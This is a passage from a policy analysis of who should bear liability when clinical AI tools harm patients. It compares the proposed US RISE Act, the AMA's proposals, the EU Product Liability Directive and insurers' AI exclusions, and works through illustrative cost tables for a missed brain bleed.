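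- Before deployment, it publishes a model card, a technical document that describes the training data, the evaluation methods and results, the intended uses and the limitations.
- It also publishes the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any the user cannot see. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing.
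- It gives professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it is suited to.
- It updates these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for any later harm that the delay causes.
- It has not acted recklessly or with wilful misconduct.

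The immunity would override state-law claims, except those for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. HeartWise would still have faced the claim about its website.

The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary rule, but that rule covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a badly designed drug. The bill would also protect a developer whose design was careless, provided that the developer was not reckless and had disclosed the problems it knew about.

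The conditions require very little testing. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's "industry peers", so if no competitor has tried its product in a working hospital, the developer doesn't have to either. The developer could state that it had never tested the tool on children and keep its immunity when a doctor used it on a child. It must disclose only the failures it knows about or discovers, which gives it a reason to limit its search for them.

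The disclosures could still help a doctor estimate a tool's error rate, if she has time to read the card and is free to refuse the tool.

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee but had not become law by 1 December 2025, when it was meant to take effect. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The AMA: protect the doctor, insure the vendor

The American Medical Association wants to move liability the other way. In late October 2026 it published a brief on clinical AI that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

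In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

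The AMA makes a good argument about the information doctors have. In an AMA example that Bettelheim describes, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check it. Making the doctor liable for that error would not prevent it.

Protecting doctors from liability when they use software "as intended" is difficult because the vendor writes the instructions. If the instructions tell the doctor to verify every result independently, a doctor who relied on a wrong result has not followed them, and she loses the protection when she needs it. If the instructions don't require any checking, the protection removes much of her reason to check. A workable law would have to specify how much checking it expects, which differs between a brain scan and a draft letter.

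Each group in this debate wants someone else to bear the risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid imposing monitoring duties unrelated to a product's risk.

### Europe makes software a product

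The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

The directive also makes those things easier to prove. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) highlights new access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. A court may apply a presumption when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it might well in a claim about a trained AI model. A company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person, but it can arrange for a supplier or customer to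 repay it.

In many countries, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is of little use to a vendor that skipped an ordinary trial that would have exposed the defect. Finland does not allow this defence, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith of each country's progress on the directive.

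The maker is liable as long as it controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that a faulty update, or a failure to supply a security update, can make the maker liable. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not money lost through an AI agent's bad decision, so it does not help JPMorgan's customers. It also exempts open-source software developed outside a business.

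Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late.

| Position in summer 2026, by Reed Smith's count | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
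| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since transposed the directive through a law that its parliament passed in October and that takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. Other countries may have acted in the autumn. Where a state misses the deadline, an injured patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The state's courts can only interpret the old national law as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows.

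The directive leaves doctors' own liability to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless developer or user of an AI system had caused an injury. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. For now, a European patient who blames the hospital's use of a tool rather than the tool itself has to rely on ordinary national law.

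### Insurers that leave AI out

A right to sue the vendor is worth little if the vendor cannot pay. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for 2026 that let insurers exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI, for policies such as those covering directors and professional errors.

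The Verisk clauses apply to AI that generates content such as text or images. They would probably not affect a tool that only flags bleeds on a scan, but they could affect one that drafts the radiologist's report. They don't change a doctor's malpractice policy, which is a separate contract. Technology companies usually insure against professional errors, but those policies often exclude bodily injury. A vendor whose general policy has an AI exclusion may therefore have no cover when a patient is hurt. Reed Smith advises companies selling in Europe to check their exclusions for similar reasons.

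An insurance exclusion can slow a tool's adoption if the hospital asks for proof of insurance before buying, because the vendor then has to find an insurer willing to study the product. If nobody asks, the vendor can sell the tool uninsured, and the exclusion only reduces what an injured patient can collect. The compulsory insurance that the AMA demands would prevent uninsured sales.

### A vendor that accepted the liability

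Some vendors have taken on liability voluntarily, including the maker of LumineticsCore, a system first sold as IDx-DR that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

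The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's diagnosis when a clinic uses it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, argues that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image should not be liable for a machine that reads it for her. In 2019 the AMA adopted a similar policy for autonomous AI. The clinic still has to act on the result, for example by referring the patient to an eye doctor.

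Doctronic's insurance for its AI in Utah is a more recent example. A company that expects to pay for errors has a strong reason to test its product first, and Digital Diagnostics did test. But the FDA required evidence anyway, and companies confident in their products are the most likely to offer to pay. These examples show that a vendor can accept liability and stay in business, but they cannot show that liability caused the testing.

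### One missed bleed, seven outcomes

Suppose a hospital makes its radiologists use an AI tool that flags brain bleeds. The vendor never tested the tool on the hospital's type of scanner. The tool clears a scan that shows a bleed, and the radiologist, an independent contractor, misses it too. The patient's losses come to $1 million. A jury would put 60% of the fault on the radiologist and 40% on the vendor, and the state makes each pay only its own share. (These figures are invented, and the European case uses the same ones.)

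| Rule | Radiologist or her insurer | Hospital | Vendor | Loss left with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law, both faults proved | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| The same, but the hospital has indemnified the vendor | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor's fault not proved, as in HeartWise | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| RISE Act, vendor meets the conditions | $600,000 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
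| AMA policy, radiologist used the tool as intended | $0 | Shares $1 million with the vendor | Shares $1 million with the hospital | $0 |
| EU directive, tool found defective | Up to $600,000, if the vendor claims it back | $0 | $1 million at first | $0 |
| Vendor accepts liability for a tool that reads scans alone | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

The RISE Act's immunity shifts the vendor's $400,000 share to someone else. In this example the patient loses it, but in a state where any negligent defendant can owe the full amount, the radiologist would pay it. The bill leaves that choice to state law, so the professionals it is meant to encourage to use AI could end up paying for the developer's share of the fault.

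The AMA's result assumes that the shield covers the radiologist's own misreading as well as the tool's error. If it covers only the tool's error, she still owes $600,000, and the hospital and the vendor share the rest. A legislature would have to choose between these two versions of the shield.

In Europe, the result depends on whether the tool was defective. Every detection tool misses some cases, so a single miss does not prove a defect. The vendor's failure to test the tool on the scanner would probably help the patient, because people can reasonably expect a vendor to check that its product works on the equipment it is sold for.

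### The party that can test or the party that can refuse

Usually only the vendor can afford to test whether a tool works. Suppose an undetected flaw in the bleed tool causes one extra injury in every 20,000 scans, and one injured patient in ten wins $1 million in damages. A trial that would reveal the flaw costs $2 million.

| Who pays for the injuries | Scans a year | Expected cost a year | What the payer can do |
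|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,000,000 | $5 million | Run the trial and save money within a year |
| Hospital | 100,000 | $500,000 | Refuse to buy until the vendor has run the trial |
| Radiologist | 14,000 | $70,000 | Refuse the tool, if the hospital lets her |

The radiologist would face a successful claim about once in 14 years, too rarely for her to learn from claims that the tool has a flaw. Insurance makes the flaw even harder to notice, because her premium barely changes. At this scale, only the vendor gains enough to pay for the trial alone. Under the RISE Act, the vendor would expect to pay nothing in claims and would save the $2 million by skipping the trial.

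Refusing has one advantage over testing because it can happen before anyone is hurt, while vendors respond to lawsuits, which take years. A start-up with $1 million has little to fear from a $5 million bill, because it can lose only what it has, and it could not pay for the trial. A hospital that expects to be liable for a compulsory tool can ask to see the evidence and the insurance certificate before it signs.

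A hospital could get around the AMA's rule by calling the tool optional and then setting a workload that nobody can manage without it. Hospitals are also poor judges of software, and one that is nervous about liability might refuse good tools along with bad ones, or buy nothing. Vendor liability is better at favoring tested products over untested ones, because a vendor reduces its liability when it fixes a flaw.

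The law's choice between holding the vendor or the hospital liable matters little when both know the risk and can negotiate easily, because they can bargain over who bears it. A liable vendor can charge more or demand an indemnity, and a liable hospital can pay less or insist on a trial of the software. The economist Ronald Coase made the general version of this argument in 1960. But the patient and the contract radiologist take no part in the negotiation, so nobody has to compensate them for taking on the risk. A rule that leaves the loss with either of them therefore gives the vendor and the hospital the least reason to test the software.

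Galasso and Luo's work on medical devices also supports using vendor liability as the brake, since it suggests that suits against makers hold back new products while doctors' liability increases demand for them. The work does not distinguish validated devices from unvalidated ones, so suits against makers may also have delayed good products.

If vendors have to carry insurance, making them liable for flaws that a reasonable trial would have found should slow the spread of unvalidated tools more than pressure on individual professionals would. The insurer then has its own money at risk and a reason to ask for the trial results. Without compulsory insurance, it is better to hold the institution that buys the tool liable, because it can reject the tool before anyone uses it. Individual professionals should be the last choice unless they have the power to refuse, as an engineer does when a project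 needs her seal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act follows similar reasoning, since it makes the company prove its car is safe before the person in the driving seat gets immunity.

The European directive may provide some evidence on this. Tools on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, so researchers could compare how much clinical testing vendors publish for products released before and after that date. They would have to separate the directive's effect from that of the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Comparing countries that met the deadline with those that missed it would be less useful, because most vendors sell the same software in all of them.
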